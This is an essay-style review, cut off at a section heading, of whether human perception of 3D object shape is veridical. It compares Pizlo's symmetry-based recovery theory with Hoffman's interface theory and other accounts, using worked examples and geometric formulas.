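# Accurate Perception and Object Shape: What Veridicality Means and Whether Shape Is Enough

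## The question and the ideas it needs

Vision scientists call perception veridical when an observer sees a thing as it is. Philosophers have long asked how much of ordinary seeing is veridical, and psychologists still debate the question. Much of the current debate concerns the three-dimensional shape of objects. Zygmunt Pizlo and his collaborators hold that people see the shapes of everyday objects as they are, because the visual system recovers them from the image using built-in assumptions such as symmetry. In *The interface theory of perception*, Donald Hoffman, Singh and Prakash argue instead that natural selection favours useful percepts over true ones, so a perceived object need not resemble reality any more than a desktop icon resembles the file it stands for.

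### One chair, several properties

A wooden chair on the far side of a room has a shape, a size, a distance from the viewer, a colour, a material and a weight. The percept is what the viewer experiences when looking at the chair, as distinct from the chair itself and the image inside the eye.

Pizlo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Current status of mathematical foundations of the Gestalt concepts in psychophysics*, use a wooden chair to explain what they think is special about shape. They point out that the percept of the chair contains no wood and weighs nothing, whereas the perceived shape is the chair's own shape, or very nearly. They compare this with a collision between two cars, which wrecks the cars but conserves their total momentum.

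The comparison confuses whether a percept has a property with whether the viewer sees the object as having it. A percept of a wooden chair is not wooden, and a percept of a large chair is not large. A percept is accurate if the viewer sees the object as having properties it does have, and a viewer can see that a chair is wooden. People once made a similar mistake about the image in the eye. Gary Lupyan, in the Psychonomic Society's *#interfacetheory*, recalls that the astronomer Christopher Scheiner confirmed in 1625 that the lens casts an upside-down image, and that a writer in 1905 was still asking how the brain turned it the right way up. The brain doesn't need to turn it, and the puzzle arises only for someone who imagines a small observer inside the head looking at the picture.

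A viewer can judge some of the chair's properties more accurately than others. The light reaching the eye carries no direct information about weight, so a viewer can only guess it from experience of lifting similar things. Grain and gloss are cues to wood, meaning image features that tend to occur with it, but a good plastic imitation has them too. The colour a viewer sees depends on which wavelengths the surface reflects, though surfaces that reflect light quite differently can look the same. People judge size and distance tolerably well in a furnished room and badly in the dark. If Pizlo and colleagues are right, people perceive shape almost exactly.

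Shape has a narrower meaning here than in everyday speech. It covers the properties that stay the same when someone moves, turns or uniformly resizes an object. These include its angles and proportions, but not its height in centimetres. A faithful doll's-house copy of the chair therefore has the same shape as the original.

### Why one image fits many scenes

Light from each visible point of the chair travels in a straight line to the eye and ends at one point on the retina, the light-sensitive sheet at the back. If a point lies *x* metres to the side of the line of sight, *y* metres above it and *z* metres away, the coordinates of its image are proportional to *x*/*z* and *y*/*z*. These two numbers don't determine the point's depth, *z*.

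Size is the first property lost in the image. Multiplying *x*, *y* and *z* by the same factor does not change the image. A chair 90 centimetres tall at a distance of three metres and a doll's chair 9 centimetres tall at 30 centimetres both span an angle of about 17 degrees. Pizlo and de Barros (2021), in *The Concept of Symmetry and the Theory of Perception*, write the relation as tan(α) = *S*/*D*, where α is the angle, *S* the size of the object and *D* its distance. The image determines the ratio *S*/*D*, but not *S* or *D* separately.

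The image also doesn't determine the object's shape, because each point could lie anywhere along its own line of sight, independently of the others. The seat of the chair is roughly square, but its image from the doorway is a lopsided quadrilateral, and a lopsided board at the right tilt would cast the same image. The same image could even come from legs that don't touch the seat.

Researchers call the task of working back from the image to the scene an inverse problem. Optics determines a single image for a given scene, but infinitely many scenes could produce the same image. As Beers and Pizlo (2024) explain in *Monocular reconstruction of shapes of natural objects from orthographic and perspective images*, a visual system can reach a unique interpretation only by imposing constraints, which are assumptions about what objects are like. For instance, assuming that the left half of an object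 mirrors the right half rules out nearly all the scenes that would otherwise fit the image of the chair. Mathematics can establish how much that assumption narrows the possibilities, but experiments are needed to find out whether human vision uses it.

A second eye helps, since the two eyes receive slightly different images and the difference depends on depth, but it does not solve the problem. Pizlo and de Barros describe depth measurements from two eyes as almost always biased and unreliable. Linton argues in *Vision: The AntiCognitive Revolution* that two other supposed distance cues, the inward turn of the eyes and the focusing of the lens, are ineffective once experimenters control for confounding cues.

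The same difficulty appears outside geometry. The light that a surface sends to the eye is the product of the light falling on it and the fraction it reflects, and the eye receives only this product. Suppose coal reflects 5 per cent of the light falling on it and chalk reflects 90 per cent. Sunlight is several hundred thousand times as strong as moonlight, so coal at noon sends the eye thousands of times more light than chalk at midnight. People still see the coal as black and the chalk as white.

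### Constancy and illusion

This stability is called perceptual constancy, which means that the percept of a property stays the same while the viewing conditions change. Someone walking round the chair receives a different image at every step but still sees one rigid object, which is shape constancy. When a person walks away to twice the distance, their height in the image halves, but they do not look half as tall. A piece of fruit looks the same colour from morning to evening.

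Constancy comes in degrees. Pizlo and de Barros, reviewing earlier work on size under natural viewing conditions, report that judgments have a small systematic error but vary a good deal from trial to trial. Results also depend on whether the experimenter asks how an object looks or what people conclude about it, a distinction Hatfield draws in *Psychological Experiments and Phenomenal Experience in Size and Shape Constancy*. A person in the distance may look a little smaller to someone who knows that the person's size hasn't changed.

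Constancy does not guarantee accuracy. If a viewer sees a permanent property accurately from every position, the percept must be constant, because the property is. But a viewer who always saw chairs as a fifth taller relative to their width than they really are would have perfect shape constancy and would be wrong about the shape of every chair. An experimenter who shows only that people recognise a shape from two directions has ruled out errors that change with viewing direction, but not a constant error like this one.

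Illusions, however, seem to be evidence against accurate perception. In the Ames chair demonstration, six unconnected parts hang in space so that from one position they cast the image of a chair. Viewers see a chair, even after they learn that the parts are unconnected. Pizlo and de Barros attribute this to a symmetry constraint in the visual system rather than to familiarity with chairs, since a chair is the only symmetrical object that fits the image. Ordinary architecture can have a similar effect. In the experiment reported in *Amodal Volume Completion and the Thin Building Illusion*, observers looked at a triangular pillar and drew the cross-section they seemed to see. From all but one viewing position, most of them drew some kind of rectangle, occasionally one so thin that it was a line. Knowing that the pillar was triangular did not help.

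Such cases are good evidence that seeing relies on assumptions, and they help researchers identify them, but they are poor evidence of how often seeing goes wrong. The Ames chair needs careful construction and a fixed viewpoint, and the illusion disappears as soon as someone turns it. Pizlo and de Barros conclude that failures under extreme conditions do not refute constancy. That is fair for parts scattered in space but a little less convincing for a pillar.

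Illusions do not, however, show that ordinary vision is accurate. Singh and Prakash, in *Exploring the interface theory of perception*, observe that a standard textbook definition of illusion, a percept that differs systematically from reality, assumes that normal percepts are accurate. When someone exposes the Ames chair illusion by turning the chair, they use one percept to correct another. That is enough for most purposes, but it cannot answer Singh and Prakash, who reject size, shape and position as terms for describing reality and so would reject both percepts.

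Lupyan argues that failing to see X-rays is a limitation and should not count as an inaccuracy, and hardly anyone disagrees. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* goes beyond such limitations and argues that percepts do not reflect the structure of the world even within the range where the senses work.

### Locke's division

The idea that shape belongs to objects in a way colour does not is much older than vision science. John Locke gave the classic statement in 1690. Primary qualities, such as shape, size and motion, belong to bodies themselves, and our ideas of them resemble them. Secondary qualities, such as colour, taste and smell, are powers that bodies have to produce sensations in us, and nothing in the body resembles the sensation. Hoffman and colleagues trace the idea back through Galileo, who held that colours and odours would not exist without living creatures, to Democritus. They call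 its modern adherents hybrid realists and place Pizlo among them. The usual evidence about colour is metamers, which are lights with different spectra that look the same colour. Some take metamers to show that colour is not part of the objective world, while other philosophers count colour as a real property of things. Hoffman and colleagues also reject the division, but they do so by classing shape with colour and taste. Unlike Locke, who classed shape with size, Pizlo gives shape a category of its own.

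### Three claims about shape

People discussing accurate perception can easily confuse three claims: that people see shape accurately; that shape is the only property they see accurately; and that seeing shape accurately is enough, because sizes, positions and distances follow from it. A person can accept any one of these claims and doubt the others.

To show that people see shape accurately, an experimenter has to compare percepts with many objects, seen from many directions and distances. Pizlo (2015), in *Philosophizing cannot substitute for experimentation*, writes that the visual system always recovers 3D shapes veridically when it uses their symmetries as constraints. Pizlo and de Barros accept that people fail to recognise bent wires and other irregular objects from new directions, but reply that real environments almost never contain such things. Other laboratories dispute the claim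 even for regular objects. Yu, Petrov and Todd (2021), in *Bilateral Symmetry Has No Effect on Stereoscopic Shape Judgments*, found that objects appeared to stretch or flatten in depth as the viewing distance changed, equally for symmetrical and asymmetrical objects.

Good results about shape alone can't show that shape is the *only* property people see accurately. Researchers would also have to test size, distance, colour and the rest equally carefully, and find that people see them less accurately. Pizlo's own statements are more guarded than this claim. The publisher's description of his *3D Shape* (2008) presents shape as the only perceptual attribute that allows unambiguous identification of an object. That is a claim about how useful shape is for telling objects apart, and it could be true even if people saw colour with complete accuracy, because many objects share a colour. In the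 2015 comment, Pizlo confines his remarks on accuracy to shape and declines to generalise about the other senses.

The claim that shape is enough appears in the same comment. Singh and Prakash quote a passage in which Pizlo says that the symmetrical shapes of objects also allow people to perceive sizes, positions, orientations and distances veridically. Taken literally, this contradicts the idea that shape is the only property people see accurately. The two claims are consistent only if shape comes first and the other properties depend on it.

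Shape by definition leaves out size, so a viewer who sees the chair's shape correctly could still mistake it for a doll's chair. Something else must set the scale, and one candidate is the ground. Pizlo stresses that natural objects rest on a common surface because of gravity. If a viewer's eyes are 1.5 metres above a level floor and the foot of the chair appears about 27 degrees below the horizontal, the viewer can work out that the chair is three metres away. The chair's height then follows from the visual angle it fills. But this calculation uses the floor, the viewer's eye height and the direction of the horizontal, and it would work just as well for a shapeless lump. To support the claim that shape is enough, researchers need to show that people judge size and distance better when they get shape right, and that the improvement does not come from the floor alone.

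### Why vision models raise the same question

A neural network that learns from photographs receives flat projections of a solid world, so the inverse problem applies to it as it does to an eye. It is trained to do well on some task, such as matching pictures to captions, which may not require shape. A network might label chairs correctly from wood grain and the usual surroundings of chairs. The project page *Human-level 3D shape perception* reports that people can reliably pick out the odd object in a set of images when it differs in three-dimensional shape, but that DINOv2 and CLIP, two standard image-trained networks, fail at this task. Larger versions of such networks fail too. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) reports the first networks to match human accuracy in experiments of this kind. They were trained on sequences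 of images from several viewpoints, together with information about the observer's own movement.

How much researchers can learn about the inside of the network from such a match depends on whether there is more than one way to achieve accurate three-dimensional vision. In UC Irvine's *List of Zyg's contributions*, Pizlo conjectures that it is so difficult that there is only one way to do it, so any computer that manages it must use the human algorithm. If he is right, researchers could infer a good deal about a network's workings from accurate answers alone. If there are several ways, two systems could give the same answers about the chair by different means, and researchers would have to examine the network's internal activations to find out whether it represents the chair's shape at all.

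## What it means for a percept to be accurate

Whether a percept counts as accurate depends on the definition of accuracy. Suppose a carton 10 centimetres wide, 10 high and 20 long lies on a table with its long side pointing away from the viewer. Its proportions are 1:1:2, but the viewer sees a box with proportions of 1:1:1.7. The viewer recognises a box and notices that it is longer than it is wide, but underestimates its length relative to its width by 15 per cent. This percept is accurate under some definitions in use and inaccurate under others.

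Most definitions of accurate perception concern the encoding, the rule that assigns a percept to each state of the world. Mathematicians write it as a function *P* from a set *W* of world states to a set *X* of percepts. For example, if a viewer sees every box with proportions 1:1:*r* as 1:1:0.85*r*, that is part of the viewer's encoding. Real perception is noisy, so the same box may look slightly different from one moment to the next, and a fuller version of *P* gives the probability of each percept for each state. The definitions work much the same with or without noise.

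### Seeing what is there

In ordinary use, a percept is accurate if the world is as it looks. David Marr, whose book *Vision* (1982) shaped the computational study of sight, took seeing to mean knowing what is where by looking. Hoffman and colleagues quote Marr's view that people compute "explicit properties of the real visible surfaces out there". They also quote Stephen Palmer's 1999 textbook, which describes veridical perception as consistent with the actual state of affairs in the environment.

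Taken strictly, the ordinary definition makes the percept of the carton inaccurate, because nothing on the table has proportions of 1:1:1.7. Hardly anyone applies it so strictly. Pizlo and de Barros count a percept as veridical if it matches, or nearly matches, the physical shape. Beers and Pizlo describe their observers' typical errors of 11 to 23 per cent in a shape's proportions as extremely good performance, and the carton's 15 per cent error falls within that range. The definition therefore needs a tolerance, and the right tolerance depends on what the viewer wants to do, since a cabinetmaker would accept less error than this.

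Marr did not think that all animals see what is there. He wrote that a frog doesn't really detect flies, only small moving black spots of about the right size. This raises a question that philosophers later pressed, which is whether a frog that snaps at a black pellet has mistaken it for a fly or accurately perceived a spot.

### How much structure the encoding keeps

Hoffman, Singh and Prakash replace the yes-or-no question with a series of conditions on *P*, each weaker than the last. The conditions concern structure, meaning the relations among states of the world, such as one box being longer than another. An encoding preserves a relation if the percepts stand in the corresponding relation whenever the states do. A function that preserves structure is a homomorphism, and one that also pairs states and percepts one to one is an isomorphism.

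On the top rung is omniscient realism, where *X* equals *W* and the perceiver sees everything there is. Nobody believes this of human beings, who see a sliver of the electromagnetic spectrum and only the front surfaces of opaque things. Naive realism requires only that the percepts be a part of *W*, and that the encoding be an isomorphism on that part. Critical realism drops the demand that percepts be part of the world at all, but still requires a homomorphism that preserves all structures. Hybrid realism, the modern form of Locke's division, is critical realism with the naive realist's condition added for shape and the like. At the bottom come interface strategies, which need only keep the probabilities of percepts systematically related to the probabilities of world states. A strict interface strategy is one that fails the test for critical realism. (An early draft used "naive realism"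 for the top rung, and some published replies still quote it that way.)

One of their simulated worlds shows the difference between a critical realist and a strict interface strategy. A robot collects cans from squares that hold between 0 and 10 of them, and it sees each square as either red or green. The payoffs for 0 through 10 cans are 0, 1, 3, 6, 9, 10, 9, 6, 3, 1 and 0, so a square with five cans is worth the most and an empty or full one is worth nothing. If the robot sees 0 to 5 cans as red and 6 to 10 as green, its percepts keep the order of the quantities, though coarsely, and it is a critical realist. If it sees 2 to 8 cans as green and everything else as red, it has a strict interface strategy, because its percepts lose that order and an empty square looks the same as a full one.

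Hoffman, Singh and Prakash (2015), replying to their critics in *Probing the interface theory of perception*, also use the ladder to classify rival definitions. The psychologist Shimon Edelman had suggested that perception is truthful if similarities among percepts mirror similarities among things. They class this as a special case of critical realism. Edelman had also suggested that a perceiver is truthful if it reliably has the same percept for every member of a class. They answer that a perceiver who sees red for both very small and very large quantities would meet this definition, yet could not tell from the percept whether a quantity was small or large.

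The ladder ranks whole encodings, so it can rank the rule that produces a percept but not a single percept of a single carton. Under the rule that turns 1:1:*r* into 1:1:0.85*r*, longer boxes look longer, a box with twice the relative length of another looks twice as long, and no two different proportions look the same. But a cube looks squat, and a box with proportions of about 1:1:1.18 looks like a cube. So the rule preserves order and ratio, but not equality between edges that run in different directions. Critical realism requires the encoding to preserve all structures. If equality of edges is one of them, a viewer with a steady 15 per cent error is on the same rung as a robot that can't tell empty from crammed, because the ladder has no separate rung for encodings that are nearly right.

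The ladder also fails to rule out some errors, because it measures whether a percept preserves structure, not whether it gets the values right. A viewer who saw the whole world reversed left to right would perceive every distance and angle correctly, and each scene would have its own percept, so the encoding would be an isomorphism. Yet the viewer would see every off-centre object on the wrong side. Similarly, a thermometer that always reads five degrees too high preserves the differences between temperatures but gets each temperature wrong.

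### Truth relative to a model

Jacob Feldman, a psychologist at Rutgers, thinks the whole question rests on a mistake. In a 2015 comment on the interface theory, excerpted on the blog Confronting Science Contrarians (2021), he calls the truism that vision is veridical "worse than wrong" because it is meaningless. The truism presupposes that a perceptual judgment can literally match a real-world measurement, and Feldman sees no clear account of what such a match would be.

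The alternative comes from Bayesian inference, a method for revising beliefs using evidence. A Bayesian perceiver gives each hypothesis about the scene a prior probability, then adjusts it according to how well the hypothesis predicts the image. Suppose our viewer expects boxes to be roughly cubic, and the image of the carton suggests a relative length of 2. If the viewer's uncertainties justify giving the image 70 per cent of the weight and the expectation 30 per cent, the best estimate is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.7. Another viewer who is used to long packing cases and expects 1:1:3 would arrive at 2.3 from the same image and weights, and both would have reasoned correctly. On Feldman's account, none of the hypotheses has to be literally true, as long as the choice among them guides action effectively.

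Feldman goes further in *What Are the “True” Statistics of the Environment?*, which argues that even if true probabilities exist, no observer can objectively determine them. In the example, then, nobody could establish that boxes really average 1:1:1 and that the second viewer's expectations are wrong.

This is a good argument about expectations, but it doesn't extend to the carton. The two viewers can lay a ruler along it, and both will read 20 centimetres against 10. Reading a ruler is also a perceptual judgment, but people with very different expectations agree on it, and a percept of the carton can match or differ from the agreed figure. Feldman also cites a remark by the statisticians George Box and George Tiao that the most one can expect of an analysis is a good enough approximation to the truth. Feldman takes "good enough" to mean good enough to guide action, but the remark still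 assumes that there is a truth to approximate.

Hoffman and colleagues welcome Feldman as an ally, but they point out that most designers of Bayesian vision models, unlike him, treat seeing as an inverse problem whose answer is the true scene. These designers would record 1.7 as a biased estimate of 2.

### What a percept is about

In *Perceptual representation, veridicality, and the interface theory of perception* (2015), the philosopher Jonathan Cohen objects to the basis of the ladder. Philosophers call the way a mental state represents the world its content. In Cohen's account, a percept is veridical if the world matches its content. The percept doesn't have to resemble what it represents. A true sentence about snow need not be white, and a veridical percept of a wooden chair need not be wooden. We have to know what a sentence means to judge whether it is true, and Cohen thinks we likewise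 have to know a percept's content to judge whether it is veridical.

Whether the viewer perceives the carton accurately then depends on the content of the percept. The percept is false if it represents the box as having proportions of exactly 1:1:1.7, but true if it represents the box only as longer than it is wide. It is also true if it represents the relative length as 1.7 give or take 20%, since that range just reaches the actual value of 2.

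Hoffman and colleagues opened their case with animals that seem to get things badly wrong. Dragonflies need water for their eggs and find it by the horizontally polarised light it reflects. They also lay eggs on oil slicks and shiny tombstones, which reflect such light too. Cohen replies that the insect has a false percept only if the content is that water lies over there. If the content is that horizontally polarised light comes from over there, the percept is true and the insect's response fails. Cohen adds that natural selection can't settle which content is right, because water and polarised light went together where the response evolved, so selecting for one was selecting for the other. Similarly, Cohen argues that the desktop icon misrepresents the file only if it means that something blue and rectangular sits inside the computer, and no user takes it to mean that.

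The objection is strongest for the can-collecting robot. Every square it sees as green yields at least 3 points, and every square it sees as red yields 0 or 1. If the content of green is "worth grabbing", the robot is never mistaken. On Cohen's reading, the simulations therefore compare two accurate encodings, with the losing robot accurate about cans and the winning robot accurate about payoffs. This result is unsurprising, since selection favors higher payoffs.

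### Testing the reply

Hoffman and colleagues accept that a percept need not be identical to what it represents, and say they never required it. They count critical realism, which requires only a homomorphism, as veridical perception, and say that it also loses in their evolutionary games. But they deny that anyone needs to specify content. Information theory measures how much a channel transmits without considering what the messages mean, and a logician can reject the inference from "*p* or *q*" to "*p*" without knowing what the letters stand for. They argue that one can likewise measure how much a percept transmits about the world and how much about payoffs. They add that payoffs are not states of the world, because a payoff is a relation between the world and an organism and disappears when the organism does.

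The argument from information theory fails for the carton. The viewer's rule gives each proportion its own percept, so it transmits exactly as much information as perfect vision would. The error can be found only by asking what the percept 1:1:1.7 is a percept of.

The same is true of the robots. Suppose that all eleven quantities of cans are equally common, so that knowing the number exactly would take 3.46 bits. The order-preserving robot's colours carry about 0.99 bits of information about the number of cans, and the payoff-tuned robot's carry about 0.95. They differ much more in the information they carry about payoffs, which is roughly 0.09 bits for the first robot and 0.95 for the second. Hoffman and colleagues write that selection pushes percepts towards carrying no information about the state of the world. In this example, tuning the colours to payoffs reduces that information by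 about a twentieth of a bit. The payoff-tuned robot groups the quantities differently, and information theory cannot be used to determine which grouping is the true one.

In 2019, in the comments under Leiter Reports' *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception*, Cohen again argued that how much information a signal carries depends on which states of the world count as the same. In "one if by land, two if by sea", the lanterns carry a definite amount of information only once somebody has decided that all sea routes count as the same. Someone must likewise decide whether four cans and five cans count as the same. Hoffman answered with a theorem: as the number of world states grows, the chance that an arbitrary payoff function preserves their structure falls to zero, whatever anybody takes the states to mean. Cohen granted the mathematics for the sake of argument, but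 replied that it shows only that preserving structure is unlikely. He said this matters for accuracy only if an accurate percept must preserve all structure, which nobody who believes in accurate perception thinks. Two lights with different spectra can look the same colour, and sizes too close together look equal, but nobody concludes that people never see colour or size. Cohen has the stronger argument here, though Hoffman and colleagues are still right that a percept carrying no information at all could be accurate only by luck.

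The point about organisms is weaker. Cohen observes that having a hand is a fact that depends on an organism, and people see their hands. A percept of a payoff can also be false. If the viewer wants to slide the carton onto a shelf 18 centimetres deep and sees the carton as 17 centimetres long, it will look as if it fits, but it will stick out by two centimetres. *Ecological veridicality*, a definition from the later evolutionary literature, starts from cases like this and requires an encoding to distinguish states that differ for at least some of the perceiver's tasks. The viewer's rule meets that standard, since boxes of different proportions always look different.

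In their reply, Hoffman and colleagues make a better argument almost in passing. A percept of a brown, dimpled bottle a metre away does not present a payoff as brown, dimpled or a metre away. Someone looking at the bottle seems to see its shape, not a payoff. If how things look fixes the content of a percept, an encoding tuned only to payoffs would indeed leave people with false percepts of shape. But the claim that how things look fixes content is the kind of premise Cohen said Hoffman and colleagues needed, and no simulation can supply it.

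Cohen's position also has a problem. Under any noise-free encoding, each percept reliably indicates that the world is in one of the states that produce it. If a man saw every pencil as a carton, he would be right that either a pencil or a carton was in front of him. Anyone who allows such loose contents will never find a misperception. Cohen leaves open what determines a percept's content, so the claim that perception is veridical depends on a theory of content as much as its denial does.

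### The spinning dancer

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, defines veridicality in a series on intuitive self-models, the pictures people have of their own minds. He calls X a veridical model of Y if there is a straightforward and accurate correspondence between the properties of X and those of Y. X belongs to the map and Y to the territory. Veridicality comes in degrees, and calling a percept veridical requires saying what it is a model of. For example, Byrnes's picture of his sock is a fairly veridical model of the sock. Similarly, the percept 1:1:1.7 is a fairly good model of the carton's shape, but it doesn't model the contents.

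Byrnes's example of a non-veridical percept was the Spinning Dancer, Nobuyuki Kayahara's animation of a woman in silhouette turning on one leg. The silhouette gives no clue to depth, so some people see her turn clockwise and others anticlockwise, and for many the direction flips as they watch. Byrnes wrote that neither percept is veridical, because the viewer is looking at a pattern of changing pixels on a flat screen, and nothing is rotating. A reader commented that the animation must have come from a three-dimensional figure that did rotate, so one of the two directions is correct. Someone who looks at an 1860 photograph of Abraham Lincoln and sees a man in a room has a perfectly good percept of the man and the room. Byrnes replied that an artist could have drawn the frames without any such figure. He thought even the source code might not settle the matter, if it was equally consistent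 with a figure turning one way with the camera in front and a figure turning the other way with the camera behind.

They agreed in the end, since one had meant the screen and the other the figure. The reader's usage is closer to how people talk about pictures, and Byrnes is right that if no figure ever turned, neither direction can be correct. The choice matters in the laboratory because experimenters often show simulated objects on screens. If they judged percepts against the screen, every percept of a solid object would be false, and they could not measure degrees of accuracy. So they compare the percept with the object they programmed, even though it doesn't exist. Someone who sees a box as 1:1:1.7 when the program specifies 1:1:2 has made a 15 per cent error.

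### When two objects have the same shape

If an accurate percept is one whose properties correspond to the object's, we still need to know which properties must correspond. For shape, geometry offers several answers, ordered by strictness. In 1872 the mathematician Felix Klein proposed that each kind of geometry is the study of the properties that a particular group of transformations leaves unchanged. Todd and Petrov (2022) apply his scheme to perception in *The many facets of shape*. Each geometry in the table allows fewer transformations than the one above it, so it preserves more of the object's properties.

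| Geometry | Changes it ignores | What must stay the same | Does 1:1:1.7 match the carton? | What else would match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topological | Any bending or stretching without tearing | Connections, number of holes | Yes | A ball |
| Projective | Distortions that keep straight lines straight | Straight edges, flat faces | Yes | A box that tapers towards one end |
| Affine | Stretching and shearing | Parallel edges, ratios of lengths along one direction | Yes | A cube, or a box that leans |
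| Metric (similarity) | Moving, turning, uniform resizing | All angles and all ratios of lengths | No | A crate of 1:1:2, however large |

Of the geometries in the table, the viewer's percept is inaccurate only under metric geometry. The viewer sees the carton with its long dimension compressed to 0.85 of its true length, and boxes that differ only by such a stretch or compression are equivalent in affine geometry. The corners the viewer sees are still right angles, but the diagonal across a long face rises at 60 degrees from the short edge instead of 63.

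Affine accuracy is a weak standard, though, because all rectangular boxes have the same affine shape. A viewer who saw the carton as a cube or a plank would be equally accurate by that standard. Todd and Petrov concede that few people would say a circle and an ellipse have the same shape. They still take affine geometry seriously because some of the information in images doesn't determine how much an object is stretched along the line of sight. They show a normal head beside one that a computer has sheared in depth, and from the front nobody can tell which is which. They conclude that shape is a collection of attributes with no single correct definition, and that exact proportions matter a great deal to a toolmaker but much less to a biologist sorting species.

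This makes Cohen's question precise, because choosing a geometry specifies how much the percept commits the viewer to. An experimenter could test this by asking the viewer to match the carton to one of several boxes, all shown at angles that make their shapes easy to see. If the viewer finds a cube and a 1:1:2 box equally good matches, the percept specifies only affine shape and is accurate. If the viewer rejects both and chooses a 1:1:1.7 box, the percept specifies definite proportions and is inaccurate.

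Pizlo takes the metric side, where shape is whatever survives moving, turning and resizing. Todd and Petrov also allow reflection, which gives a left and a right glove the same shape. Invariance of the percept is a real test, because it separates two viewers who would both report 1:1:1.7 for the carton on the table. Suppose Anna sees everything compressed in depth by 15 per cent. When the carton is turned sideways, its long side runs across her view and looks the correct length, while its short side, now in depth, looks too short. At 45 degrees, the four corners of its top look like 99 or 81 degrees instead of 90. Ben's error is constant, like that of the viewer who always saw chairs as a fifth too tall. He sees 1:1:1.7 whichever way the carton points, so only he passes the test. The observers of Yu and colleagues, for whom objects stretched or flattened in depth with viewing distance, were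 more like Anna.

A percept is private, so Pizlo and de Barros suggest checking it by asking how many planes of mirror symmetry the observer sees in the object. Three planes parallel to the faces indicate a shoebox, and five indicate a pizza box or a square rod. (They give six for a cube, which in fact has nine.) The carton has five, and so does a box of 1:1:1.7, so Ben would also pass this test. Anna would pass when the carton points straight away from her but fail when it is at 45 degrees, because the skewed box she then sees has only one plane of symmetry. Counting planes is a good check that someone sees a box as a box, but it doesn't reveal the box's exact proportions.

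### Bodies that bend

None of this covers a friend walking across a café. Her arms swing and her knees bend, so the distances and angles between parts of her body keep changing, and by the metric standard she has a new shape at every step. Yet she still seems to keep some stable form. The philosopher E. J. Green argues in *Structure Constancy* that viewers see something as constant here that is neither shape nor size.

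An object's compositional structure, as Green uses the term, consists of a division into parts that do not overlap, the approximate places where the parts join, and their approximate shapes. The visual system tends to draw the boundaries where a surface curves inwards most sharply, a rule that Hoffman and Richards formulated in 1984, long before Hoffman's interface theory. The positions of the joints must be specified relative to the parts themselves. When a friend walks, her elbow moves relative to the viewer and to the centre of her body, but it stays at the end of her forearm.

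To show that people see this structure, Green compares a drawing of a human figure with two altered versions. In one, the limbs have moved at their joints, and in the other, the joints are in different places. Green chooses the drawings so that the moved limbs change at least about as much of the picture as the displaced joints do, yet only the moved limbs look natural. The evidence is Green's own impression rather than a measurement, though readers can check it against theirs.

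If the carton has a hinged lid, opening it changes the carton's metric shape but not its body, lid or hinge. A viewer who sees all three, and sees the body's proportions as 1:1:1.7, perceives the right parts and joint. The parts' shapes need only be approximately right, because even an upper arm bulges as it moves, and Green gives no figure for how close they must be. Of the definitions that involve shape in any detail, the percept is most likely to be accurate under Green's.

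Pizlo and de Barros think their approach can handle bodies too. They say animals are made of roughly rigid parts, so the theory needs only a larger group of transformations than rigid motion. But by their definition, a group must contain the combination of any two of its members. An elbow can bend by 100 degrees but not by another 100 after that, so the movements a body allows do not form a group. A theory of what stays the same in a moving person has to include the joints and their limits.

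## The mathematical case that shape can be recovered from images

By the metric standard, a viewer sees the carton's shape accurately only if they see its proportions as exactly 1:1:2. The carton's symmetry helps make these proportions recoverable from a flat image. Any point in the image, taken alone, could lie at any depth. But the carton's left half mirrors its right half, so an image that shows both halves contains, in effect, two views of one half. Comparing them yields depth, much as comparing the images in the two eyes does.

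### Pairs of matching points

An upright plane along the carton's length divides it into equal halves. Each corner on the left has a partner on the right, and the plane bisects the line joining them at a right angle. The same holds for any mirror-symmetrical object, such as a chair or a car.

The simplest kind of image is orthographic, which means that it keeps each point's horizontal and vertical position and drops its depth. A photograph taken from far away with a long lens comes close to this. The lines that join partners are parallel in the object, so they are parallel in an orthographic image too. Let the horizontal axis of the image run along them, and let two partners appear at horizontal positions *p* and *q*. Write σ for the slant of the symmetry plane, meaning the angle between the line of sight and a line perpendicular to the plane. The depths of the partners are then:

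*z*₁ = −½(*p* + *q*) tan σ + ½(*p* − *q*) cot σ

*z*₂ = −½(*p* + *q*) tan σ − ½(*p* − *q*) cot σ

These formulas put the midpoint of each pair on the plane and make the line between the partners perpendicular to it. The viewer can measure *p* and *q* in the image, so the only unknown is σ, which is the same for every pair. For an object with fifty visible pairs, symmetry therefore reduces a hundred unknown depths to one unknown number.

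Each value of σ gives a different symmetrical object, and all of these objects cast the same image. Beers and Pizlo call them a one-parameter family and describe each member by its aspect ratio, which compares its extent across the symmetry plane with its extent in one direction within the plane. As σ increases, the object's width shrinks in proportion to 1/sin σ and its length grows in proportion to 1/cos σ, so the ratio of length to width grows with tan σ. The table shows four members of the family for the carton, seen from far away and at its own level, with its symmetry plane at 45 degrees. All four boxes are 10 centimetres high.

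| Slant assumed | Width (cm) | Length (cm) | Length ÷ width | Compactness (sphere = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 27.3 | 14.6 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| 30.5° | 13.9 | 16.4 | 1.18 | 0.49 |
| 45° (the real carton) | 10.0 | 20.0 | 2.00 | 0.45 |
| 60° | 8.2 | 28.3 | 3.46 | 0.36 |

### Settling the proportions

Compactness is the ratio *V*²/*S*³, where *V* is an object's volume and *S* is its surface area, and it does not depend on size. A sphere has the highest value, and squashed or stretched objects have lower ones. Beers and Pizlo compute it for the convex hull, the shape that tight wrapping would make around the object, because the volumes of thin parts such as a bird's wings are hard to estimate. A visual system that always chose the most compact member of the family would avoid absurdly long or thin interpretations.

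For the carton, though, this rule gives the wrong answer, because the most compact box is at 30.5 degrees and is only 1.18 times as long as it is wide. The rule works better for objects that are compact in plan. If a chair is 90 centimetres high with a square seat 40 centimetres across, and the wrapping around it is roughly a box, the most compact box consistent with its image from the same viewpoint is the correct one. Beers and Pizlo also use a variant, *V*/*S*³, which favours objects with a small range of depth.

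A second plane of symmetry can settle the proportions exactly. The carton also has an upright plane of symmetry that crosses its middle from side to side. When a viewer looks down at the carton from an angle, the other members of its family lean, because the stretching that turns one member into another runs obliquely to the carton's edges and turns its rectangular sides into parallelograms. A leaning box has lost its crosswise symmetry, so only the real carton has both planes. Beers and Pizlo use this by building one family from each plane and searching for the two members, one from each family, whose depths agree best. Many things with one overall plane of symmetry have parts with two, such as the wheels of a car.

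This method depends on the viewpoint. When the carton is seen from its own level, every box in the table is upright and has both planes, so requiring the second plane rules out none of them.

### What perspective adds

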